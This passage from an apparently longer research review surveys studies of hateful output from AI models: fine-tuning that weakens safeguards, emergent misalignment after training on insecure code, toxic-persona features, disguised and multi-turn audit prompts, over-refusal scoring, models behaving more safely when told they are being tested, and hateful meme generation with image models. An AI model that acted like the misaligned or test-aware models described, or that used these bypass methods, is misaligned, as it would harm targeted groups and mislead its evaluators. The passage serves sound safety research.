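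The researchers then sent each copy 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark that covers hate speech, crime, stereotypes, fake news and unqualified advice. Another language model judged whether each reply carried out the request. Fine-tuning substantially increased compliance in all four combinations of model and data. The size of the increase depended partly on the random seed. After four passes through Dolly, Llama complied with 73% to 82% of the requests.

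As a control, the researchers kept the questions but replaced the answers with ones Llama had written itself. Llama complied with far fewer unsafe requests when trained on its own answers than when trained on the original ones. After one pass through the Dolly questions, it was even safer than before fine-tuning. This suggests that the damage comes from something new in the answers and not from fine-tuning itself.

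One plausible explanation is that the answers in these collections go straight to the task. Qi and colleagues found that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of a reply. Training that favours a direct opening could therefore weaken refusals even if every example is harmless. Fraser and colleagues cite two studies that fit this explanation. In one, training on school mathematics problems weakened the safeguards of Llama-2-7b-chat. The other found that examples with lists or mathematical formats were especially damaging.

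A model can comply with a hateful request mildly or viciously, so the researchers also scored the replies to hate-speech requests with Perspective API, the toxicity detector that Gehman and colleagues used. Fine-tuning on Dolly raised both the average and the maximum toxicity of Mistral's replies. Llama complied more often after the same training, but the average toxicity of its replies changed much less. When a user asked for political insults to use at a family dinner, the benchmark counted both models' replies as compliance, but Llama's was essentially harmless and scored 0.04, while Mistral's was a list of abuse and scored 0.90.

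Refusal rates alone can be misleading, as the results for GPT-4o-mini (the July 2024 version, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service in 2025) show. The model complied with fewer unsafe requests after fine-tuning than before. The researchers suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during or after the training, and the company's log recorded a check against its usage policies before the new model became available. But when the fine-tuned model did answer a hate-speech request, its reply could be more toxic than anything from the original. One reply threatened to kill the reader for voting.

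Toxicity scores also need careful interpretation. When asked to insult Asian students, a fine-tuned Llama model once refused and called the user xenophobic, a reply that scored 0.55. On another try, the same model wrote the insult, and that reply scored 0.65. The detector barely distinguished the refusal from the hateful reply, and a test that sent the request only once could have recorded either one.

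Both open-weight models in this study are small, and a larger one might lose less of its safeguards. Deliberate attempts to remove safeguards appear to work on both large and small models. In 2026, a team led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI found that it could remove the safeguards from all 21 leading open-weight models it tested, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*.

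### Emergent misalignment

In the experiments described so far, a model became more hateful after training on hateful text, or more willing to grant hateful requests. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report a stranger result in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment or explanation. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks, as one would expect.

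The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight unrelated open questions, such as what to do when bored or what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. These answers included advice to hire a hitman to kill a husband, a claim that AI should enslave humans, and praise for Nazi ideology. In a repeat of the experiment with GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

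These rates cover every kind of harmful answer, so the rate of hateful output must be lower. They also depend on the questions. One referee pointed out in the article's *Peer Review File* that every model except GPT-4o had a rate of about 3% or less on another set of questions, which was fixed in advance. The researchers replied with GPT-4.1's rates on the same questions, which were much higher than GPT-4o's.

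Three control experiments narrow down the cause:

- Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code is not enough.
- Models trained on the same insecure code did not become misaligned when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security.
- Models trained to stop refusing harmful requests granted such requests but did not show the same broad misbehaviour. The insecure-code models usually still refused them.

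Betley and colleagues concluded from the second control that the apparent intent behind the training replies matters, because supplying flawed code for a lesson is helpful, whereas slipping a flaw into a stranger's program is malicious. The control also fits the simpler explanation the sceptical referee preferred, that the mention of a class is a strong cue and the model learns to write bad code only when that cue is present.

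The study first appeared as a preprint in February 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in January 2026. It also reports an experiment with number sequences. The researchers told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers. Many of the numbers it produced had unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4o on the numbers without the instruction. This copy also gave misaligned answers, especially when a question had the same format as the training data. Copies trained on numbers from an ordinary or a helpful GPT-4o gave almost none. A filter that looks for offensive words would not flag such a dataset.

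Later experiments confirm the effect in newer models. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained four models on the same insecure and secure code. They asked the same eight questions 30 times each, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 (worst) to 100 (best).

| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
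| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on secure code did not harm the GPT models, but it lowered the scores of both Qwen models. So part of the Qwen models' decline after fine-tuning on insecure code is probably a side effect of fine-tuning in general.

### The "toxic persona" inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause of broad misalignment inside GPT-4o. They first showed that training on data other than code can also produce it. They wrote sets of 6,000 questions on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and trained GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. Every set caused broad misalignment, and subtle mistakes caused slightly more of it than absurd ones.

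They then compared the network's activations before and after the training, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few recognisable parts:

$$\mathbf{h} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i a_i \mathbf{d}_i$$

- $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations at one layer of the model for one token.
- $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that stands for feature $i$, such as a topic or a tone of voice.
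- $a_i$ is how active that feature is, and for most features it is zero.
- $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant.

The researchers' autoencoder had 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 whose average activity rose most after the harmful training and tested each one by steering, which here means adding a multiple of that feature's direction to the activations:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

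A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. Steering provides evidence that the feature causes the bad behaviour. If the feature merely became active alongside the behaviour, adding it to a healthy model would not produce that behaviour.

Ten features passed this test most clearly, and the researchers named the strongest one "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it responds mainly to speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. Several of the other features represent sarcasm. Further evidence came from o3-mini, a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. After it was rewarded for bad answers during training, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy"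 persona.

The toxic persona feature may also give early warning of misalignment. When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, the model became visibly misaligned only once the bad ones made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code, but the feature was already clearly more active at 5%.

The misalignment proved easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues briefly trained their insecure-code version of GPT-4o on secure code, and after 35 steps only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, lowered the rate to 0.5%. The paper gives different figures for how many good examples were needed, from 120 to a few hundred, but all are far fewer than the 6,000 bad ones.

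This repair was incomplete, as a wider range of tests showed that some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Training on good advice from another field seems to stop the misbehaviour from spreading without removing the tendency to write insecure code.

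### A hidden character or a stock villain

One possible explanation of these results is that pretraining teaches a model to write many characters, including villains from fiction and online arguments, and that fine-tuning on bad examples makes it more likely to write as a villain. Nazis are stock villains, so a model playing a villain might well praise them. This explanation is simpler than the idea that a hateful character hides behind the polite assistant and fine-tuning lets it out.

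The accounts differ about what should happen when a developer removes a model's restraints without adding bad examples. If the restraints were hiding a malicious character, it should then appear. It did not appear in the models that Betley and colleagues trained to stop refusing, or in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. That version scored 7% on Wang and colleagues' misalignment test because of a few specific faults, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it showed no general malice. It became broadly misaligned only after training on wrong answers, to about the same degree as the ordinary version did after the same training.

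This result also counts against a third account, proposed in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), that narrow fine-tuning erodes safety training, because a model with no refusal training has little to erode. Erosion may still play some part, because when the researchers trained o3-mini with rewards instead of example answers, the version without safety training became more misaligned than the safety-trained one.

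If the villain account is right, the relevant features come from stories and arguments in the pretraining data. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, using four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They trained each model on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Afterwards, between 17% and 35% of the models' answers were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after training on good advice about the same subjects. They then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features responsible. Many were about villains, domination and coercion, and they often came from opinion blogs and fan pages about fictional characters. Because the models' makers have not published their training data, the researchers could identify the kind of text that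 probably formed the features, but not the specific pages.

Steering with different features produced different harmful personas. In Gemma 3 27B, one feature made the model call itself a "harmful assistant" and made 62% of its answers misaligned, far more than fine-tuning had. In Gemma 2 9B, one feature made the model fantasize about being worshipped by the whole world. Another produced rigid rules for how men and women should behave, which is closer to hateful output, and made 35% of answers misaligned. This variety is more consistent with a range of roles than with a single hidden personality.

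Vetter and colleagues also trained models on the villainous documents themselves, each paired with a suitable question. The highest rate of misalignment was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. They also had a language model write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Training on these produced a rate of 10.4%, with much less incoherence, while answers inspired by random documents produced 4.0% in the same model. The subject matter therefore contributes to misalignment, but so does the form of the training data. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the role of assistant. If so, training on forum posts would be less likely to make a chatbot villainous in general than training on villainous answers to users' questions, although this experiment did not use posts from hate forums.

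The *Nature* referee doubted that the models learn personas, since the misaligned answers are a minority and vary from one try to the next. The researchers replied that the effect occurs at every level of randomness they tested, and pointed to the features that OpenAI had found. Steering shows that these features can cause the behaviour, which answers much of the objection, but it does not show that the model has one stable character.

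Two other experiments suggest that it does not. Costa and Vicente asked models to play 100 different people and rate moral statements from 0 to 5. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 73% of the time, compared with 19% before the training and 48% after training on secure code. Across the four models, the ratings for a given character became much less consistent, though training on secure code caused most of the same drop. Training on insecure code seems to make all the roles a model can play less well defined, as well as favouring the dark ones.

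*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether misaligned models identify themselves as misaligned. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad examples and asked the resulting models 350 questions, including some about stereotypes and discrimination. They also showed each model descriptions of a safe and a harmful AI system and asked which it resembled. Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the harmful one at least 96% of the time. Models trained on insecure code or on bad legal or security advice chose the safe one every time, yet they gave harmful answers to 65% to 97% of the questions when judged by the worst of ten tries.

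A model that had taken on a single, self-aware villainous persona would not answer like this. The mismatch between what a fine-tuned model says about itself and how it behaves also makes asking it about itself an unreliable check. Weckauff and colleagues found direct tests of behaviour more reliable, but even those can miss a lot if each question is asked only once. Every model in the study looked more harmful over ten tries than over one.

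## Tests of chatbots and downloadable language models

Audits measure how a model behaves with all its training and safeguards in place. In an early example from 2023, researchers writing for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center sent five chatbots direct and disguised requests that a terrorist might make, and about half of the requests succeeded.

Later audits of hateful output use different standards for how a chatbot should respond to a hateful request. Some give the best marks for refusing and others for explaining what is wrong with the idea behind the request, so the same model can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

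### ADL's audit of open-weight models

In December 2025 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published *The Safety Divide*, an audit of 17 open-weight models, including versions of Google's Gemma, Microsoft's Phi, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The ADL's researchers wrote ten requests and sent each one to every model ten times, producing 1,700 replies. Some requests drew on antisemitic stereotypes or asked for Holocaust denial. Others asked about explosives, untraceable guns, or the addresses of a city's synagogues and the nearest gun shops. The researchers imagined a user who wants such material but has no technical skill, so they framed some requests as schoolwork or as a passage for a book.

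On ADL's scale from 0 to 100, Phi-4 scored highest at 84 and Gemma-3 lowest at 57. The models gave a harmful reply to the Holocaust-denial request 14% of the time, or about two dozen times. None refused a request based on an antisemitic trope about a global conspiracy. ADL calls this a profound failure, but a reply that debunked the trope would also have counted as not refusing.

The requests about guns and synagogue addresses drew harmful replies much more often, at rates of 68% and 44%. The overall scores therefore reflect how models handle dangerous information as well as hate. Most of the addresses Gemma-3 supplied were wrong, so the harm in those replies is hard to judge.

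Phi-4's high score fits the earlier test by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, in which its image descriptions were almost never toxic. It refused 63% of ADL's requests. Gemma models refused least of any family and most often added disclaimers to their answers. A small version of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, had the lowest refusal rate of any single model, but some of its answers were partly nonsense. A model too weak to follow a request can have a low refusal rate without giving very useful answers.

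### A score that rewards refusal

ADL combined three rates into its score:

$$S = w_R R + w_H (1 - H) + w_E (1 - E), \qquad w_H = 1 - w_R - w_E$$

- $R$ is the share of replies with wording typical of a refusal.
- $H$ is the share with words from a list of harmful terms.
- $E$ is the share with phrases such as "for educational purposes only", which ADL treats as a sign that a model is getting round its own rules.
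- $w_R$, $w_H$ and $w_E$ are weights that add up to 1.

ADL gave refusal extra weight for requests it thought no model should ever answer. It did not use equal weights of one third, which only simplify the arithmetic. ADL also tested two of OpenAI's closed models for comparison. GPT-4o refused 82% of the time, with a harmful rate of 0% and an evasion rate of 1%. GPT-5 refused 69% of the time, with a harmful rate of 26% and an evasion rate of 6%.

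$$S_{\text{GPT-4o}} = \frac{0.82 + 1.00 + 0.99}{3} \approx 0.94 \qquad S_{\text{GPT-5}} = \frac{0.69 + 0.74 + 0.94}{3} = 0.79$$

ADL published 0.94 and 0.75. The difference for GPT-5 presumably comes from the weights, which varied from request to request.

A model that refuses every request in plain terms has $R = 1$ and $H = E = 0$, so it scores 1 whatever the weights are. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b scored 0.99 by declining nearly every request, and ADL left it out of most of its results as an outlier.

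At equal weights, a reply that patiently refutes Holocaust denial rather than declining to discuss it scores at most 0.67, because it earns nothing for refusal. If it contains a word from the harm list, its score drops to 0.33. This could easily happen, since the listed terms for hate speech include "racist", "sexist" and "discriminate", which people often use to condemn hate. A polite essay in favour of denial might contain none of the listed words and score 0.67, twice as much as a rebuttal that contains one.

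ADL reviewed replies by hand and focused on unambiguous terms, which probably removed some of these errors, but it warns that others may remain. It did not report the models' system prompts or randomness settings, and it describes the study as exploratory.

A high refusal rate can also mean that a model refuses useful requests. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on requests to rewrite hateful posts to remove the hate. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%, depending on the model and the collection of posts. Refusals were most common for the collection that named the most social groups, probably because the models treated the name of a group as a sign of harm. A model that often refuses such requests could score well in ADL's audit and still be of little help to a moderator or a teacher.

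### GPT-5's lower score

GPT-5 appeared less safe than GPT-4o, the model it replaced. ADL attributes this to "safe completions", the partial or general answers that OpenAI designed GPT-5 to give where GPT-4o would have refused outright. On one of the ten requests, GPT-4o refused 40% of the time and GPT-5 never did.

The score cannot show which explanation is right. An answer that discusses a stereotype is longer than a refusal and more likely to contain a listed word, so a model that switched from refusing to discussing stereotypes would have a higher harmful rate even if it never endorsed one. A partial answer that included something dangerous would raise the rate in the same way.

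For hateful requests, ADL's description of the replies favours the policy explanation. GPT-4o began its answers about one antisemitic trope with a warning that the topic was sensitive. GPT-5 usually left out the warning and addressed the trope in the answer itself. For requests about weapons, where even a partial answer may be useful to the person asking, it is still unclear which explanation is right. ADL could find out by having people rate both models' replies without knowing which model wrote them.

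### Whether newer models write hate less readily

Researchers can best judge progress by repeating an old test on new models. HateBench, a benchmark published in 2025, collected hateful text from six language models, mainly to test whether detectors would recognise it. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* and ran it on the same six models and three others.

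Becker and colleagues used three negative and three neutral or positive requests about each of 34 groups defined by race, religion, origin, gender, sexuality or disability. They gave each model three versions of every request, one plain and two using disguises from the original study, and sent each version three times. Each model therefore produced $6 \times 34 \times 3 \times 3 = 1{,}836$ replies. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, did most of the labelling, which the original team had done by hand for its own replies.

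| Model in the 2026 test | Hateful replies, 2025 | Hateful replies, 2026 | Declined, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,079 | 455 | 1,043 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 312 | 0 | 1,137 |
| Vicuna-7B | 703 | 874 | 201 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 677 | 873 | 111 |
| Dolly-v2-7B | 551 | 857 | 8 |
| OPT-6.7B | 310 | 742 | 24 |
| GPT-5-nano (August 2025) | – | 0 | 1,521 |
| gpt-oss-20b | – | 0 | 1,520 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | – | 1,253 | 6 |

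Only OpenAI's models improved. GPT-3.5 wrote less hate because one of the two disguises no longer worked on it, and GPT-4 wrote none because neither worked on it. Both disguises were already known, so OpenAI may have trained its models or set its filters to catch them. The results therefore do not show how the models would respond to a new disguise.

The results for the four old open-weight models show how noisy the counts are. Becker and colleagues used the same versions as the original team, yet each model produced more hateful replies than before, and OPT produced more than twice as many. The difference must therefore come from the labelling or from details of how the researchers ran the test. Becker and colleagues checked 900 of the labels by hand and found that 78.5% of the replies GPT-5-mini had labelled hateful were hateful. GPT-5-mini disagreed with them most often about OPT. It made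 no mistakes on the samples from GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b, so the counts of zero for those two models are more reliable than the other counts.

Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 is newer than the four old open-weight models but wrote more hate than any of them, so a later release date does not make a model safer. Its 1,253 hateful replies exceed the 918 negative requests it received. Either it answered some neutral or positive requests with hate, or GPT-5-mini mislabelled several hundred of its replies. The effort a developer puts into refusals seems to matter more than the release date.

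GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss-20b each scored zero by declining more than 1,500 requests. At least 600 of those requests must have been neutral or positive, although many were disguised, which was itself a reason for suspicion. GPT-5-nano is a smaller version of the GPT-5 that ADL tested, so its result is some evidence that OpenAI had not simply relaxed its safeguards against hate, though the two models may well behave differently.

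### Producing hate and failing to rebut it

A chatbot can also fail by passing on a hateful claim without comment. ADL's AI Index, a much larger audit published in January 2026, focuses on this problem. Between August and October 2025, ADL researchers held more than 25,000 chats with ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Llama (*Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism*, 2026). They aimed to write as ordinary users would, not as people trying to extract hate.

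The chats covered classic antisemitic tropes, hostility to Zionism or Zionists, and other extremist narratives. The five formats were survey questions, open-ended requests, multi-step conversations, document summaries and image interpretation. Both people and AI systems assessed the replies.

Claude had the highest overall score, 80 out of 100. Grok had the lowest, 21, according to Gizmodo (2026). Gizmodo lists the other models as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4. Grok did very well on survey questions about Jews and Zionism but scored zero on five of the 15 tests.

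ADL scored the models on whether they recognised a harmful or false theory and explained to the user what was wrong with it. A low score can therefore result from two different failures. In document summaries, the format in which the models did worst on average, some set out the arguments for a theory that Jews control the financial system without mentioning that it was harmful. In other chats, models wrote hateful material themselves, such as a script in which a video presenter blames economic collapses on Jewish-controlled banks.

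The script is hateful disinformation that someone could publish unchanged. The summary may accurately describe a hateful document, which a historian or moderator might want, but it is still risky for a user who doesn't know the theory is false. The Index combines both failures into one number, so Grok's score of 21 does not mean that it produced hate in 79% of its chats.

The scores also depend on what ADL counts as antisemitism. The UN's working definition of hate speech excludes attacks on states, while ADL's anti-Zionism category covers hostility to a political movement as well as to its supporters. The models rebutted classic antisemitic tropes better than anti-Zionist claims. That gap may be due partly to weaker safeguards and partly to disagreement about which claims need a rebuttal.

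### Conversations of ten turns

In July 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, published *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026). The study used longer conversations to test ten systems on antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. Six were general-purpose chatbots, three were companions marketed as friends or partners, and one was Arya, the chatbot of Gab, a social network that far-right extremists use.

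For each subject, the analysts played a curious user, a committed believer and someone thinking about acting on extreme views. Two analysts separately held each conversation. Both began with the same two messages and then responded to what the chatbot wrote, sending up to ten messages in all. This gave 18 conversations and 180 replies per system, or about 1,800 replies in total. Both analysts scored every reply from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk) and discussed their disagreements. A score of 4 or more counted as high risk and meant that the reply clearly supported harmful beliefs or hostility, or went further.

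| System | Type | Average risk | High-risk replies out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General-purpose | 1.1 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | General-purpose | 1.3 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | General-purpose | 1.4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General-purpose | 1.4 | 2 |
| Llama, through Meta AI | General-purpose | 1.8 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 | General-purpose | 1.9 | 14 |
| Character.ai | Companion | 1.6 | 5 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 |
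| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 |
| Gab's Arya | Fringe | 4.2 | 162 |

The nine mainstream systems gave 54 high-risk replies, or one in 30. The rate was about 2% for the general-purpose chatbots and 6% for the companion chatbots. However, replies within a conversation are not independent, so Gemini's 14 high-risk replies could come from just a few conversations.

The high-risk category also covers more than hateful output. Among the 54 mainstream replies, the analysts found conspiracy theories 17 times, encouragement of political action 17 times, dehumanising language once and no Holocaust denial. When the mainstream chatbots failed, they usually went along with a user's suspicions or suggested acting on them, and very rarely insulted a group.

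Arya, by contrast, gave high-risk replies to 57 of 60 messages about Jews, 57 of 60 about migrants and 48 of 60 about women. The average risk of its replies was the same at the start and end of a conversation. It often added conspiracy theories that the user had not mentioned, but it argued against violence. Dukić and colleagues conclude that a system's design affects risk more than the user's words do. The difference between Arya and the others is far too large to be due to chance, but the study cannot show whether Arya's training or its standing instructions cause it.

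In the mainstream systems, average risk rose from 1.6 on the first turn to 2.1 on the tenth. Nomi's rose by 1.5 points, Replika's by 0.8 and DeepSeek's by 0.5, while Claude's did not rise. In some conversations, Nomi rejected extremist ideas at first but had adopted them by the tenth turn.

The length of the conversation may not be the only cause of this rise. The analysts chose each follow-up message based on the chatbot's last reply and pressed harder where it seemed to give way, so the later messages were probably more difficult. They also set up the companions to be "edgy" and "judgement-free", among other traits. Some people may use companions this way, but the setup could explain part of the gap between companions and other chatbots. To isolate the effect of length, researchers could send the same final message at the start of one conversation and at the end of another.

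### How framing changes the answer

A model may respond differently to a request for the same hateful idea depending on whether the user asks directly, as part of a story, for a research project or late in a friendly chat.

In HateBench, Becker and colleagues found that, across nine models, about 13% of replies to plain requests were hateful, compared with 39% of replies to disguised ones. The models also refused disguised requests more often (40% against 21%). Some models seem to recognise a known disguise and refuse whatever is inside it, while others answer the hidden request.

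Safety tests in general show the same pattern. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark in standard use, but that every model tested did worse under deliberate attack.

A hateful passage is a more natural continuation in fiction, because many stories in the training data contain bigoted dialogue. Novelists also have good reasons to write bigoted characters, so a developer cannot refuse every request for one. This may help to explain why models in ADL's AI Index did best on survey questions. A model may have learned to answer correctly when asked whether a claim is true, without learning to refuse to write a script in which a character expresses that claim.

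Requests framed as research pose a similar problem, because real researchers, teachers and moderators frame their requests the same way. ADL therefore expected fewer refusals in its audit of open-weight models when a request was framed as research for a report. Developers intend some of the drop in refusals, so an auditor has to read the replies to find out whether the model explained the hateful material or simply supplied it.

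Milder wording can also get more agreement than open extremism. In the ISD study, mainstream chatbots agreed uncritically in 25% of their replies to curious users, but in only 14% of those to committed believers. The believers' messages were more obviously extreme, which probably made them easier for safeguards to detect. A test that used only crude requests would miss this weakness.

In a long conversation, the chatbot's own earlier replies become part of the text it continues. Dukić and colleagues suggest that its early cautions lose influence as the conversation grows, and that developers' efforts to please users may also make it more likely to agree. They did not test either idea. Qi and colleagues found that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of a reply, which suggests another possible cause. If a companion chatbot opens its tenth reply in the same warm tone as the previous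 nine, it has already passed the point where a refusal would normally begin.

### Tests in other languages

In March 2026, during a war between the United States and Iran, ADL compared how ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok responded to antisemitism in English and Persian. It asked eight questions and collected 800 replies, as The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported. All four chatbots were worse at identifying and rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English. Their Persian replies often avoided a direct answer or accepted part of an antisemitic premise that the English replies rejected.

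ADL's *Lost in Translation* describes a question that used a word for Jews as an insult. The chatbots recognised the slur in English, but in Persian they discussed national interests and seldom mentioned antisemitism. ChatGPT also supplied nearly 300 links to sources in English and none in Persian, so a Persian reader had less to check its answers against. These examples show that the chatbots failed to rebut hate, but not that they write more hateful text of their own in Persian.

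*AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025), an audit for the news-rating company NewsGuard, found a similar gap in news reporting. Ten leading chatbots, tested in seven languages, made more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English. The failure rate was over 50% in Russian and Chinese. That figure includes cases where a chatbot gave no answer, and the false claims were about news in general, so it is not a rate of hateful disinformation.

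However, English is not always the safest language. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) measured how often four open-weight models refused many kinds of harmful requests in English and five Indian languages. It also varied a cue about whether the model was in real use or being tested. The table gives two models' refusal rates in English and Kannada, a language of southern India.

| Model | Language | Cue: real use | Cue: explicit test |
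|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | English | 71.9% | 87.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Kannada | 93.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | English | 80.9% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | Kannada | 63.8% | 88.9% |

Qwen3 refused less often in Kannada than in English, while Gemma-3 refused more often. These figures do not cover harmless requests, which Gemma-3 might also refuse more often in Kannada, so its higher refusal rate does not necessarily mean that it recognizes harm better in that language.

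In all 24 combinations of model and language, the models refused more often when told outright that they were being tested. For Qwen3, being told this also reduced the gap between English and Kannada from 17 percentage points to less than three. If a model detects that it is being audited, the results could therefore overstate its safety and hide most of its weakness in a particular language.

### Why scores from different audits do not compare

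Grok came last of six in ADL's AI Index, but in the ISD study Grok 4 had the second-lowest average risk of ten systems. Both results could be correct. The Index tests took place in 2025 and may have used a different version of Grok. They also included document summaries and images, while ISD's analysts tested only conversations. Even in the Index, Grok did well on survey questions, so its rank depends heavily on the task.

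The same model name can refer to different systems. The DeepSeek-R1 that refused least often in ADL's open-weight audit was a version with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. ISD's results for DeepSeek-R1 are therefore weak evidence of how that version behaves.

The audits also penalise different behaviour:

| Audit | What the testers sent | What counted against a model | Who judged |
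|---|---|---|---|
| ADL, open-weight models | Ten requests on hate, weapons and targets | Not refusing, disclaimers, listed words | Keyword search with human review |
| ADL, AI Index | Questions, conversations, documents and images | Failing to recognise and rebut a theory | People and AI systems |
| Dukić and colleagues | Conversations of up to ten turns | Supporting harmful beliefs or actions | Two analysts |
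| Becker and colleagues | Plain and disguised requests about 34 groups | Writing hateful text | GPT-5-mini, with some human checks |

A chatbot that calmly refuted every hateful claim would do very well in the AI Index and the ISD study, but only moderately in ADL's open-weight audit. One that refused everything would do better in the open-weight audit than in the AI Index, which is also ADL's, unless it explained its refusals. Scores can't be converted from one audit to another because the audits rank replies differently.

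Comparisons within a single audit are more reliable because the same judges score every model's responses to similar requests. A large gap, such as the one between Arya and the mainstream chatbots, is good evidence of a real difference, but a gap of a few points is not, given how much the counts for unchanged models shifted between the two HateBench studies.

A single clear example in an audit is enough to prove that a model is capable of a particular failure, but not to show how often that failure happens in ordinary use. None of these audits covers a model released since the summer of 2026, so their results may not hold for the newest chatbots.

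## Tests of image and video generators

Most image generators respond to a hateful request with either a picture or nothing, whereas a chatbot can explain what is wrong with the request. Researchers therefore measure how often a generator returns a picture, and how many of those pictures a person or a detector judges hateful.

### Early tests, 2023 and 2024

In *Unsafe Diffusion*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2023) generated 17,208 images with four text-to-image models, including Stable Diffusion. They used three sets of harmful requests, mainly from 4chan and the prompt-collection website Lexica, and one set of captions for everyday pictures. They built a classifier to sort the results into safe images and five unsafe kinds: sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political.

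The classifier labelled 14.56% of all the images unsafe, but this average depends on the mixture of requests. In a summary of *On the Generation of Unsafe Images and Hateful Memes From Text-To-Image Models*, Qu (2023) gives a range of 15.8% to 50.6% for harmful requests and a rate of 0.5% for the everyday captions. Some of that 0.5% may be the classifier's own mistakes. Hateful images made up between 0.09% and 2.72% of each model's output.

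Stable Diffusion had the highest unsafe rate of the four models (18.9%) and DALL·E 2 the lowest (7.2%). The summary describes all four as open source, but OpenAI never made DALL·E 2 open source. The researchers presumably used a public imitation, so the 7.2% rate is not evidence about OpenAI's own service.

The second half of the study concerned variants of known hateful memes. People who want to attack someone online often merge a notorious cartoon figure with their target by hand. Qu and colleagues took a collection of these variants, used a program to describe how each one showed its target, and tried to recreate them with Stable Diffusion and three public editing methods. DreamBooth fine-tunes the model on a few pictures of a subject so it can draw that subject in new scenes. Textual Inversion leaves the model unchanged and learns a new "word" for the subject. SDEdit adds noise to an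 existing picture and has the model remove the noise, guided by a new description.

DreamBooth worked best, and 24% of its pictures were successful variants. The rate across all three methods was 14%, so the other two averaged about 9% if the researchers made the same number of pictures with each. A DreamBooth user would need about four tries for each usable picture. That was much faster than drawing by hand, although it took some technical skill. Current systems can edit an uploaded picture in response to an ordinary sentence.

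A year later, Schneider and Hagendorff (2024), in *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, tested the five Stable Diffusion models most popular on Hugging Face and the five most popular on Civitai, a site where users share altered image models, as of 16 June 2024. They wrote 50 prompts about nudity, sex, violence and public figures, ran each one 20 times per model with different random noise, and produced 24,000 images. A commercial classifier rated 35.5% of the images safe on average. The safest model was Stable Diffusion 3, the newest of the ten, at 55%, and the least safe was Epic Realism, a Civitai model, at 18%.

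The researchers stress that no model refused a prompt. Since plain diffusion models cannot refuse in words, this mainly confirms that the models ran without a separate check. The study also provides little evidence about hate itself. Only two of the 50 prompts, accounting for 400 of the 24,000 pictures, concerned hate crimes, and a picture of a hate crime can be used to condemn the crime.

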